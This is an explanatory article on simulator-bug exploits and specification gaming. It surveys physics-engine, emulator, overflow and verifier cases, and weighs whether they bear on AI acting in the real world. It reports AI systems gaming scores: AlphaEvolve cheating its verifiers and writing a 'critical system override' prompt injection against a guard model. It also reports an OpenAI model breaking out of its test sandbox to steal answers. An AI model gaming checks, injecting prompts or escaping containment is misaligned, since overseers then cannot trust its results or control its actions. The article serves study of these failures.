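# Whether simulator-bug exploits bear on AI acting in the real world

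## What simulator-bug exploits are and why their relevance is disputed

A simulator-bug exploit is behaviour that scores well in a simulation only because the simulation differs from the world or rules its makers meant it to represent. Programs that learn or evolve by trial and error have found such exploits since at least the 1990s. Researchers disagree about what these exploits imply for AI systems that act outside simulations.

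In *AI Learns to Walk*, a 2019 video by the programmer Code Bullet, a simulated robot made of blocks in a human shape was supposed to learn to walk. Instead, it folded its legs underneath itself, hooked them together and slid along the ground on its side. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, uses the case to illustrate a class of behaviour that depends on errors in the simulator. A real robot in that position would presumably lie where it fell, but the simulated one kept moving because the task relied on wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics.

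### Agents, optimizers and simulators

The program that controls the robot is an agent, meaning that it receives observations and chooses actions. To learn, it needs a score. In reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, the score is a number called a reward, which the agent receives as it acts. *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from across machine learning by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. In evolutionary algorithms, the score is called fitness. These algorithms copy a population of candidate controllers with small random changes, measure the fitness of each (how far it walks before it falls, for example) and breed the next generation from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a similar collection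 by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020), explains this process.

An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts the agent to raise its score, whether by reinforcement learning or by evolution. It distinguishes walking from sliding only by the score each one earns. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the same point about an error in the code that computes the reward. For an agent that happens upon the error, it is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works".

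Researchers do much of this training in simulators, programs that stand in for a world. Physics simulations often run much faster than real time, and a simulated robot doesn't need repairs after a fall. There are several kinds of simulator, which go wrong in different ways.

The walker moved in a physics engine, which computes how bodies move, collide and respond to forces. Most engines, and much scientific software, use a numerical solver, a routine that approximates the solution of an equation in small steps. The simplest solver, the Euler method, treats velocity as constant within each step, so a body at position $x_t$ with velocity $v_t$ moves to $x_{t+h} = x_t + h v_t$ after a step of length $h$. The error is small for ordinary motion, but Lehman and colleagues describe an early simulator in which errors accumulated once motion became fast enough. An optimizer can push a simulation into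 conditions like these.

An emulator imitates the hardware of a games console or an old computer, so that the original game runs on it unchanged. The simulated world is the game itself, including its programming errors, all of which a perfect emulator would reproduce. An agent that uses one of these errors is still playing the game as it was released, even though it departs from the rules the game's makers intended.

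A simulator can also be a learned model, which is a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict what a world will do next. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a network's imitation of the shooting game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that, in the imitation but not in the real game, kept the monsters from firing and put out fireballs as they began to form.

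### Exploits and specification gaming

An exploit here means the use of a flaw to get a result that the designers did not mean to allow. Simulator-bug exploits are a type of specification gaming, which Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. When the objective is a training or test score, this behaviour is usually called reward hacking.

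Much specification gaming involves no simulator bug. The best-known example is an agent that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's own score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without ever finishing the race. The game behaved as its makers had built it to, and the fault lay in the choice of score. With the walker, the fault could easily have been in the simulated floor instead, because a score such as distance travelled would work well enough on a real floor.

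Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by whether the reward or the environment was flawed, but they admit that the distinction is not fixed. In one of their examples, researchers trained agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then took over the units and fought competently. The researchers repaired the boundary of that area, so the case counts as a flaw in the environment. If they had instead subtracted points for crossing it, the same behaviour would have been classed as reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using "task specification" broadly enough to include the choice of training environment, which makes every simulator-bug exploit a case of specification gaming.

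Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formalize the reward side in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. This condition is very demanding because, over the set of all policies (rules for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness), two reward functions can meet it only if one of them is constant, meaning it gives the same reward whatever happens.

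That definition compares two rewards in one world. For simulator bugs the natural comparison is one reward in two worlds. Write $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ for the average score of a policy $\pi$ in the simulator, and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ for what the same policy would earn, by the same scoring rule, on the real system. The loss on moving from one to the other, $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$, is the reality gap. Some gap is normal, since no simulator is exact, and a policy can lose a little in the move without having exploited anything. In a simulator-bug exploit the policy owes its high score to the departure itself: correct the physics and the score collapses. (For a game there may be no physical original. The comparison is then with play under the rules as the makers meant them.)

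### The disputed inference

The walker matters to people outside robotics because of an inference that many of them draw from it. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. Optimizers have found and used flaws in simulators that the designers did not know about.
2. Real systems, such as software, sensors, markets, laws and the people who run them, also hold usable flaws.
3. A capable agent can find and use those flaws without the millions of free retries that a simulator gives.

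If all three hold, a capable agent in the real world should be able to exploit real systems roughly as the walker exploited its simulator.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Learning a controller often takes millions of recorded steps, and in a simulator a failed attempt takes a fraction of a second and has no lasting effect. In the real world, a failed attempt can break the robot, lock an account or alert an administrator. An agent that needs a million attempts to find a flaw in a bank's software will probably not get that many.

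The dispute over the relevance of simulator bugs is about whether the simulator cases should change anyone's expectations about real systems at all. Whether agents will exploit real systems is a separate question. They might do so even if the walker gives no reason to expect it, and direct observation of real systems could settle the question.

### The artifact reading

On the artifact reading, simulator-bug exploits provide information about faulty simulators but little about AI in the real world. A physics engine can get physics wrong, and this kind of error cannot occur in the physical world itself. The walker slid because a program miscalculated its contact with the ground, whereas contact with a real floor does not depend on a calculation. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that such cases may seem irrelevant to the real world, "where there are no simulator bugs", but they reject this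 view, arguing that the underlying fault is a designer's false assumption.

The artifact reading can also be defended without denying that the real world is full of buggy software, because a simulator is an unusually favourable place to hunt for flaws. Security technologist Bruce Schneier (2021) points out in *When AIs Start Hacking* that before an AI system can start on a problem, someone has to formalize the rules of the environment, set a goal and supply feedback on progress. Simulations come with all of this, and he thinks this is why most examples of reward hacking at the time came from them. The ambiguity of most other systems protects them, at least in the near term. Schneier does not hold the artifact reading himself, though. In the same essay, he expects trouble in tax codes and finance, which are well specified and almost entirely digital.

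How organisations adopt technology also supports this reading. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the boat race and similar cases "amusing examples". They think that agents built to maximize a single objective over a long period will, in open-ended real settings, be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous". They also expect such agents to fail early. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ran red lights or stole, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it a consequential job. Narayanan and Kapoor are arguing against the fear of catastrophic misalignment, which is much broader than simulator bugs, but their argument also applies to them.

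Lehman and colleagues classify most of their simulator cases as "unintended debugging," in which an exploit exposes a fault and the researcher patches it. In several of these cases, evolution then produced legitimate ways of moving. On the artifact reading, the walker shows only that the simulator had a fault.

People who hold the artifact reading accept the first premise. The blunt version of their view is that the second premise is false because reality contains nothing comparable to a simulator bug. The more careful version is that real systems do have flaws, but the third premise is false because the conditions that let an optimizer find flaws in a simulator do not exist outside it.

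### The exploitability reading

The exploitability reading accepts all three premises and treats the simulator cases as small instances of a general phenomenon. Dharna and colleagues state this view about as strongly as anyone, writing that "optimization pressure does not respect the nominal boundaries of a task". The StarCraft agents are a good example, because their training did not distinguish between winning a battle and stumbling into a different piece of software that would win it for them, and the second was easier to learn. That process does not depend on the environment being simulated.

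On this view, real surroundings offer more to exploit than simulated ones. *Real is rich*, an entry in a reference collection on AI alignment, lists ways to win a chess game played across a real table that are not in the rulebook. A player could annoy the opponent, switch pieces while the opponent looks away, bribe the referees or sabotage the cameras. The companion entry *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to human intelligence, if people cannot search all the best strategies in it and cannot use its known mechanics to rule out with confidence that some event will occur or that some goal is attainable. Tic-tac-toe, treated purely as a logical game, is at the poor end of the scale, and the real world is at the rich end. These definitions and thought experiments illustrate the second premise but do not show that an agent would succeed at such exploits.

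Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask in *Extinction Risks from AI* what a model environment must contain to inform arguments about the dangers of very powerful AI. One feature they list is dynamics that the agent's designer did not know about. They observe that this feature is typically missing from idealized simulations in which designers treat bug use as illegitimate. If they are right, dismissing the simulator-bug cases as cheating means ignoring the part of the simulation that most resembled the real world. However, their argument is limited to optimization of unlimited power, and they take no position on whether the danger is real.

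Supporters of the exploitability reading can reply that the need for many retries comes from one particular way of searching. The walker's optimizer searched blindly, trying very many actions and keeping what scored. An agent with foresight reasons about a system before acting on it and may need only a few attempts. Dharna and colleagues argue that models trained on a broad record of human knowledge bring a richer set of tools to the same kinds of exploits. Well before such agents were common, Krakovna and colleagues noted that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. If so, the problem gets worse as agents become more capable, and a more capable agent may pass tests that would catch a less capable one.

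### Evidence for each premise

The first premise is well supported. Lehman and colleagues printed 32 anecdotes selected from 90 submissions, and Dharna and colleagues add 26 more, 16 of them new. Case reports like these establish that exploits happen, but they cannot give a rate, because nobody submits anecdotes about simulators that were not exploited. Tests of the simulators themselves help a little with estimating the rate. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (2015) cites a 2007 comparison by Boeing and Bräunl of seven physics engines, all of which gave obviously wrong answers to certain simple problems about solid objects. The engines have changed since then, but the concern remains. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) presents a tool that repeatedly alters a simulation's starting state and checks whether the engine still obeys basic laws of physics.

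The evidence relevant to the second premise comes from outside simulators. It includes counts of exploitable flaws in deployed software, experiments in which an optimizer works directly on physical circuits or sensors, and field studies of how people, markets and legal rules respond to automated pressure. Transfer tests, in which researchers take behaviour from the simulator and run it on the real system, do not settle the dispute. If the walker's slide fails on a real floor, that slide was an artifact of the simulator, but the real floor or the software that drives the real robot may still have a flaw of its own.

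Evidence for the third premise has to come from agents that face real systems and get few attempts. Some of it comes from controlled experiments with language-model agents in ordinary software, and some from incident reports. *AIs as Modern Genies*, a September 2026 essay by Schneier and Raghavan, describes a test that July in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its isolated environment onto the internet and into another company's systems to steal the answers. Incidents like this involve systems that nobody simplified for a study, though a single incident doesn't allow the comparisons that experiments do.

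All three premises concern what an agent can do. Whether an agent that learns by trial and error will actually do it depends partly on what its training rewarded. Researchers study this directly by letting a model earn rewards by exploiting flaws in one setting during training, then checking whether it looks for flaws in another.

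## Case reports from physics engines, emulators and numerical solvers

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims published work on simulated creatures whose bodies and controllers evolved together. The bodies were made of connected blocks, and a small neural network set the torque at each joint. Sims selected the creatures for walking, swimming or jumping, and some succeeded by exploiting mistakes in his physics engine. A few lines of algebra show why one of these exploits worked.

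### Physics engines

Lehman and colleagues report that Sims's engine at first used the Euler method. Some swimming creatures evolved to exploit this by twitching small body parts very quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

To see where the speed came from, take a single body part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, with frequency $\omega$ in radians per second. Its acceleration is $-\omega^2 x$, where $x$ is its distance from the resting point. With a time step of length $h$, the Euler method updates position and velocity like this:

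$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n$$

The part's energy per unit of mass is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$. On a real spring without friction, $E$ never changes. But if we put the updated position and velocity into the formula, the cross terms cancel and leave

$$E_{n+1} = \left(1 + (\omega h)^2\right) E_n.$$

Each Euler step multiplies the energy by slightly more than one. On a plot of $v$ against $\omega x$, the true motion follows a circle, but an Euler step moves along the tangent, so it always ends slightly outside the circle.

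The energy gain depends heavily on how fast the part swings. Suppose $h$ is 0.01 seconds, or 100 steps per simulated second. A part with $\omega = 2$ swings about once every three seconds and gains about 4% in energy over one second, which nobody would notice. A part with $\omega = 20$ swings about three times a second and gains 4% at every step, which multiplies its energy by $1.04^{100}$, or about 50, over one second. At $\omega = 40$, one second multiplies the energy almost three million times. Halving the time step doubles the computation and still leaves about a sevenfold gain at $\omega = 20$.

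Unlike a free spring, a swimmer has motors driving its joints and water slowing it down. Drag makes this kind of fault easier to miss. If drag removes energy at a rate of $c$ per second, the simulated energy grows only when $\omega^2 h > c$. With $h = 0.01$ and $c = 1$, the threshold is $\omega = 10$. Slower motions die away, as they should, but faster ones gain energy from the numerical error. A programmer who tested the engine only on slow movements would find nothing seriously wrong. This may also be why the creatures twitched small parts, since a light part can swing faster than a heavy one under the same force.

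Selection could reach this exploit through small improvements, so finding it required no knowledge of numerical integration. A mutant that twitched slightly faster would gain slightly more energy, swim slightly further and leave more offspring.

Sims's jumpers exploited a fault in the collision code. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, an error threw it into the air. Other creatures evolved paddle-like limbs and travelled by hitting themselves with them. This would not move a creature in the real world, because the paddle and the body push on each other equally hard in opposite directions. Sims's engine had a bug in its treatment of momentum, so the pushes did not cancel and each blow moved the creature along. Sims warned in his paper on the creatures that any bug that leaks energy, and even round-off errors, will "inevitably be discovered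 and exploited by the evolving creatures".

In a later experiment by Nick Cheney and colleagues, evolution could change the simulator's time step by changing the robots' bodies. The robots were soft and built from small cells. To save computing time, the simulator estimated the time step each robot needed, and it used longer steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells, which made the steps very long. The lowest cells could then sink into the ground before the engine checked for a collision. The engine corrected the overlap by pushing them out. Sinking in had met no resistance, so the push added energy to the simulation, and the robots vibrated across the floor. A real robot could not gain energy this way because it could not sink into a solid floor.

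Some odd results in these experiments came from the scoring rule rather than a bug. When Sims scored walkers by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A real tower also picks up speed as it falls, so the engine's physics was correct here.

Commercial engines have had similar bugs. NERO, released in 2005, is a video game in which players train robot soldiers. During its development, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb vertical walls. The developers traced this to a little-known bug in Torque, the game's engine. After they fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls.

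In most of these cases a repair ended the exploit, which fits the artifact reading, but one repair is not always enough. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their well-tested model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The evolutionary search put all the atoms at the same point in space, where the model gave a very low energy. The physicists patched the model to forbid this. The next run produced arrangements that scored extremely well but violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Their model had presumably been tested only on arrangements that physicists thought worth considering, while the optimizer could try others.

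### Games and emulators

In Q\*bert, an Atari game, the player hops between the platforms of a pyramid while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play it and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, an optimization method from the 1970s. The method starts from a network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. At each update it makes 798 copies with random changes, runs each copy on the game, and moves the network towards a weighted average of the 50 best. The network's only input is the screen, and the method uses only the final scores to choose the best copies.

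One of the resulting networks finished the first level and then began to jump from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the second level, but the platforms started to blink and the score rose rapidly, to nearly a million points by the time limit. The best previous result by a learning program was around 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues. The game's own counter resets to zero after 99,999. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this an "in-game bug" and say they do not know its cause.

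The trained network could not repeat the trick reliably. The researchers ran it 30 times, with up to 30 idle moves at the start to vary the conditions, and it scored poorly in 22 of those runs. Its average was 263,242 points, about what eight scores near a million and 22 low ones would produce. Two further training runs with the same settings averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points, and three runs with a different evolution strategy did no better than 12,775. So an optimizer can be capable of finding a flaw and still miss it in most training runs. The blinking platforms seem to require a particular sequence of moves before they give any reward, whereas fast twitching earns a little more reward with every small increase in speed.

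A second trick from the same experiments is harder to classify. The agent waits until an enemy is right beside it and then jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the agent loses a life this way but earns enough points for killing the enemy to win the life back. Lehman and colleagues describe the same behaviour as a known bug, in which the game fails to count the jump as a lost life. On the first account, the agent is exploiting a scoring rule rather than a bug. Chrabaszcz and Hutter also co-wrote the later article, so even first-hand reports can disagree about what an agent exploited.

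An exploit in an emulated game could rely on an error in the emulator or in the game itself. One could find out which by playing the same moves on an original console. If the platforms blink there too, the error is in the game. Neither account of the Q\*bert bug reports this test. Lehman and colleagues treat the flaw as the game's and add that the original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about it.

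Whether the flaw was in the emulator or the game matters to the wider dispute. An emulator error would be much like Sims's collision bug, a mistake in an imitation of something else. If the error was in the game, the agent found a flaw in real commercial software that people had played for decades, though it had the help of a running score and unlimited new games.

Another case in the collection more clearly involves a flaw in real software. In 1997, students in an artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose squares extremely far from the centre. It evolved to play such a move right away, which won many games because the opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting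 the game. Although the board existed only in software, the crashes happened in working programs.

### Numerical overflow

Computers store most numbers in a fixed amount of space, and a calculation can overflow, meaning that it produces a number too big for that space. In one common format the largest whole number is 65,535, and adding one to it gives zero, as a car's odometer returns to zero after all its digits reach nine.

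In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the brakes that stop aircraft when they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums. A good controller stops the plane quickly without straining the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but almost at once he had controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers.

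He could not find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The controllers were braking so hard that the calculated force overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force meant zero strain, so the worst possible landing could get a perfect score.

As with the fast twitching, an approximation worked in the range its author had in mind but failed at an extreme. A person designing a brake would have no reason to try a force that large. Blind search does not rule out unreasonable values, and it kept the extreme ones because they scored well.

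### Verifiers in computer-assisted mathematics

Optimizers still exploit weaknesses like these in evaluation code. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a large language model rewrites programs, an evaluator scores each version, and the best versions go on to further rounds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most and improved on several.

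The evaluator, or verifier, does the job that a simulator does elsewhere. A mathematical statement may concern every point on a line, or require two lengths to be exactly equal, but the verifier usually checks a finite number of points at limited numerical precision. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited these gaps instead of solving the problem. The mathematician Terence Tao, a co-author, wrote in a blog post, *math discovery at scale*, that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in their verification code.

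It happened on the very first problem they tried. The task was to find a function $f$ that makes the following ratio as large as possible:

$$\frac{\min_{0 \le t \le 1} \int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}$$

The top line measures how much $f$ overlaps with a shifted copy of itself, at the worst shift. Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can never exceed 0.411, and the best known example reached about 0.37. The team let AlphaEvolve propose any function and calculated the integrals numerically. Each time, it eventually proposed a highly irregular function that the numerical method integrated incorrectly, producing an impossibly high score.

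For example, suppose a program estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 by checking its height at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function $\sin^2(100\pi x)$ is zero at every one of those points, so the program returns an area of zero, although the true area is one half. If the denominator of a ratio is an area estimated this way, the computed ratio can be arbitrarily large. Georgiev and colleagues say that in a new attempt they would allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, a restriction that had worked well on related problems.

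The second case involved geometry instead of integration. The problem was to find the smallest share of all possible triangles that a large network can contain, given its share of all possible links. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already found the exact curve, and the team wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it without being told what the problem was. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks, which the verifier plotted as points on or above the true curve. The verifier then joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area earned a better score.

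The true curve bulges upwards between its corners, so a straight line from one corner to the next passes below it, through combinations that no network can have. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off as much of the bulge as possible and beat the theoretical optimum. After the team replaced the straight lines with bounds that follow from a proved inequality and can't drop below the true curve, AlphaEvolve converged on the right answer.

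In both cases the researchers could tell something was wrong because the result violated a known limit on valid answers. On an open problem with no known limit, a moderate exploit would look like a discovery until someone checked the construction by other means.

The repair to the triangle problem works because any remaining error can only make the score worse. The team built the same property into a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of small movements, so the team divided the sofa into tiny cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This left nothing to gain from fooling the verifier. The method guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, slightly below their best estimate of 1.84.

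Other problems needed more specific safeguards. In one, AlphaEvolve had to arrange cylinders of equal width so that each touched all the others. The usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by a number that approaches zero as the lines become parallel, which magnifies rounding errors. To stop AlphaEvolve from using nearly parallel cylinders, the team required every contact to lie inside a cube 100 units wide. In another, AlphaEvolve had to find a polygon in which every corner is equidistant from four other corners. According to Tao's post, the first verifier accepted distances that were only approximately equal, and AlphaEvolve exploited the tolerance.

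Exact checking closes many of these gaps, but it is slower. For one problem, the team compared a fast verifier that used ordinary rounded arithmetic, which they called leaky, with a slower and more reliable one that used exact fractions. Sims could similarly have traded speed for accuracy by shortening his time step. Some problems avoid this trade-off. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to discrete objects, which a program can check without rounding or sampling, but the mathematician still has to design "harnesses whose scores genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

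One strange exploit came from a logic puzzle. Three guards stand in front of three doors that hide \$0, \$100 and \$110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only when the question concerns the prize behind Door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. AlphaEvolve had to write a program to ask the questions, and a cheap language model played the guards. The score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

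Within minutes AlphaEvolve found a strategy that guarantees \$110 if the guards follow their rules. The strategy earned only \$83 on average, because the cheap model playing the guards made mistakes on convoluted questions. AlphaEvolve identified this problem and simplified the wording, which raised the average to \$94. Then it proposed prompt injection, feeding a language model text that overrides its instructions. "We attack the framework of the simulation itself," it wrote. The final version told the guard that a "critical system override" was in effect and that it must answer truthfully, whatever its role. This earned the full \$110 every time.

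This is a simulator-bug exploit by the definition used so far, because a guard who really was bound to lie would have ignored the override. Unlike in the older cases, the system described the weakness in words before using it, whereas Feldt's controllers and the Q\*bert agent found theirs by blind search. The weakness was also in a working language model, rather than in a rounding error or a faulty collision check, and people use such models for many purposes besides playing guards in puzzles.

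### What the anecdotes leave out

These reports show how optimizers exploit simulators, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution and chose the best replies, which they call "greatest hits". An exploit entered the collection only if someone noticed it, found it surprising and remembered it, and the editors then selected it. The 90 replies can't be converted into a rate because nobody knows how many experiments the field had run.

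The collection may make exploits look more common than they are, but it also leaves out exploits that nobody noticed or reported. Sims noticed the twitching swimmers because they moved at absurd speeds. In an engine with the leak worked out above, a slow swimmer would also get a few percent of free energy, and the researcher would take the result as genuine. Exploits that improve a result but leave it believable rarely become anecdotes. Researchers also fix many bugs without writing about them, which is one reason Lehman and colleagues made the collection.

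Studies that report everything they tried give a better estimate of how often agents exploit bugs than a call for anecdotes does. Chrabaszcz and colleagues chose eight Atari games to cover a range of difficulty, and they report finding bugs in one of them. But eight games is a very small sample, and the researchers found the odd behaviour by watching the agents play, so they could have missed a less conspicuous bug in one of the other seven.

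Georgiev and colleagues set out to describe all 67 of their problems, including those they tried only briefly and those where AlphaEvolve failed. They report cheating on some problems and precautions against it on others, but they don't say how many problems involved cheating. That number would also be hard to interpret, because the team got better at writing verifiers as the project went on. AlphaEvolve cheated every time on the first problem they attempted, which they partly blame on their own inexperience.

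## Arguments over whether the real world has bugs

Sims's simulated swimming creatures got free energy from integration errors in the Euler method. A real fish that twitches its fins faster has to get the energy for the extra motion from food. Physical law is what bodies do, so no body can depart from it, and nature has no equivalent of an integration error or a force that overflows to zero. The view that these exploits are artifacts of simulation rests on this point and on a second one, that flaws are much harder to search for outside a simulator.

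### The price of a failed attempt

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare the program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar feedback loop, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which supplied better data. This took over two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever errors have serious consequences and simulation is difficult. They see even stricter limits on learning by experimenting on people and organisations.

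A little probability shows how strongly such limits affect blind search. Suppose that each attempt at an exploit succeeds with probability $p$, and that after a failed attempt someone notices and shuts the agent out with probability $d$. The chance that the agent succeeds before anyone shuts it out is

$$P = \frac{p}{p + d - pd}.$$

Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt finds the exploit, $d$ the chance that someone stops the agent after a failed attempt, and $P$ the chance that the agent finds the exploit before it is stopped. In a simulator nobody intervenes, so $d = 0$, and with unlimited retries the agent is certain to find the exploit eventually ($P = 1$). If $p$ is one in a million and $d$ is one in a thousand, $P$ falls to about one in a thousand. Limiting the agent to 1,000 attempts lowers $P$ about as much, even if nobody is watching. Real systems can therefore have many flaws and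 still be fairly safe from blind search, as long as people notice failures far more often than attempts succeed.

The protection depends on $p$ being tiny. An agent that can work out a promising attack in advance might succeed once in ten attempts ($p = 0.1$), and against the same defenders it would win 99% of the time. Even defenders who caught one failure in ten would stop it slightly less than half the time.

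Noise also makes exploits harder for an agent to use. A simulator can usually repeat a run exactly, but conditions for a real robot, such as the floor surface, always vary slightly. This variation most affects exploits that need a precise sequence of actions, like the Q\*bert network's million-point trick.

### The designer's false assumption

Krakovna and colleagues address the claim about physics in DeepMind's 2020 reply. They attribute the walker's slide to a "failure of abstraction". An abstraction is a simplified account of a system that leaves out details its maker thinks won't matter, and it fails when one of them does. Their example outside simulation is an AI system that manages traffic. Its designer may assume, perhaps without stating or even thinking of it, that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, and a sufficiently clever agent could discover one.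 Krakovna and colleagues expect more such mistakes as tasks grow too complex for researchers to consider every detail.

This description fits some simulator exploits better than the word "bug" does. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2020 experiment by Bowen Baker and others in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. The first version of the playground had no edges, so the hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards behind it forever. In a later version, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because an agent moved by applying a force to its own body, whether or not it was touching the ground. The program worked as written, but its makers had not required agents to push off from something, which made no difference until an agent stood on a box.

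The earlier notation for the reality gap can cover both the walker and the traffic system. Let $e$ be the environment in which the agent acts and $m$ the designer's model of it, which may be only a set of expectations. A policy $\pi$ surprises the designer when $J_e(\pi)$ is high and $J_m(\pi)$ is low, meaning that it works when it should fail according to the designer's model. For the walker, $e$ is the simulator and $m$ is ordinary physics, so $J_e(\pi) - J_m(\pi)$ is the reality gap. For the traffic system, $e$ is the real network with its real software, and $m$ is the network as documented.

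A simulator follows its own rules as strictly as nature follows its laws. Sims's engine carried out every Euler step exactly as he had written it. The energy leak counted as an error only because he meant the program to represent limbs in water.

Simulators and the real world differ in where an exploit takes effect. The walker's slide disappears on a real robot because real floors behave as the designer assumed. An exploit of the traffic system would already be in the real world, with no later step at which it could fail. Krakovna and colleagues add another difference that counts against the artifact reading. A sandboxed simulator prevents the agent from reaching its own objective. Outside one, the objective is stored on a computer or in somebody's head, and the agent may be able to change it.

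### From software to bare physics

In the DeepMind reply, the bug is in the designer's model of the world rather than in the world itself. But every model is incomplete, and most omissions are harmless. An omission matters only if the agent can exploit it to get a higher score.

In software, one programmer's code relies on another's description of what a function does, and any error in that description may be exploitable. Counts of known software flaws show that such errors are common. Tax codes and access rules also rest on assumptions about what people will do. The analogy with the walker holds well for engineered systems like these.

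Stones and water have no documentation for their behavior to depart from. To find an exploit here, an agent would need a usable gap in people's knowledge of physics, and the physics of everyday motion has survived centuries of testing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist on the other side of the debate, gives a good example of a harmless omission. His entry in the online reference work Arbital, *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, mentions that a thrown pebble exerts a gravitational pull on the Moon. A designer who ignores this pull has left out a real effect, but an agent presumably couldn't use it, because the agent couldn't isolate any effect that it controlled.

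People can know the laws of nature without knowing everything those laws allow. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. Without a demonstration or an explanation, that person would not recognise it as a solution. The machine breaks no law of nature, but it depends on facts the person doesn't know.

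Dharna and colleagues report a modern case. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual optics experiments from standard laboratory parts and calculated the quantum state each would produce. He wanted complex forms of entanglement, in which the properties of several photons are correlated. The program had two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions (roughly, both red, both green or both blue). Krenn therefore took $3 \times 3 = 9$ dimensions as the upper limit, but a week later the program had found a state with ten.

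This was not a simulator bug. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would contribute one pair of photons, but the program had arranged the parts so that all the photons came from either the first crystal or the second, with both possibilities in superposition. The photons' crystal of origin then became an additional property to entangle. Another physicist, Leonard Mandel, had used a similar technique in the early 1990s, but Krenn didn't know about it.

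Krenn's program and the walker both did something their designers thought impossible. Researchers call what Krenn's program did a discovery because they wanted the result and the physics was right. Krakovna and colleagues admit they have no objective way to separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones.

The failure-of-abstraction argument therefore extends to bare physics, but it predicts fewer surprises there. People understand a body walking on a floor very well, so an agent can do little that would surprise them. Quantum optics left more room for surprise. Sensors and circuits fall in between, because their designers deliberately ignore part of the physics. For example, one evolved circuit scored well as an oscillator by picking up radio waves from nearby computers.

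### Rich domains

Yudkowsky argues mainly from the number of options the real world offers, not from designers' mistakes. Most things in the real world interact with many other things, so almost any real problem has solutions outside the official ones. *Real is rich* lists ways of winning at a real chessboard, and the entry on real-world domains adds drugging the opponent and making badly designed circuits act as a radio to reach the internet. *Rich domain* ranks tic-tac-toe on a real table as richer than Go as a logical game, even though Go has far more positions, because the real table comes with an opponent who might take a bribe.

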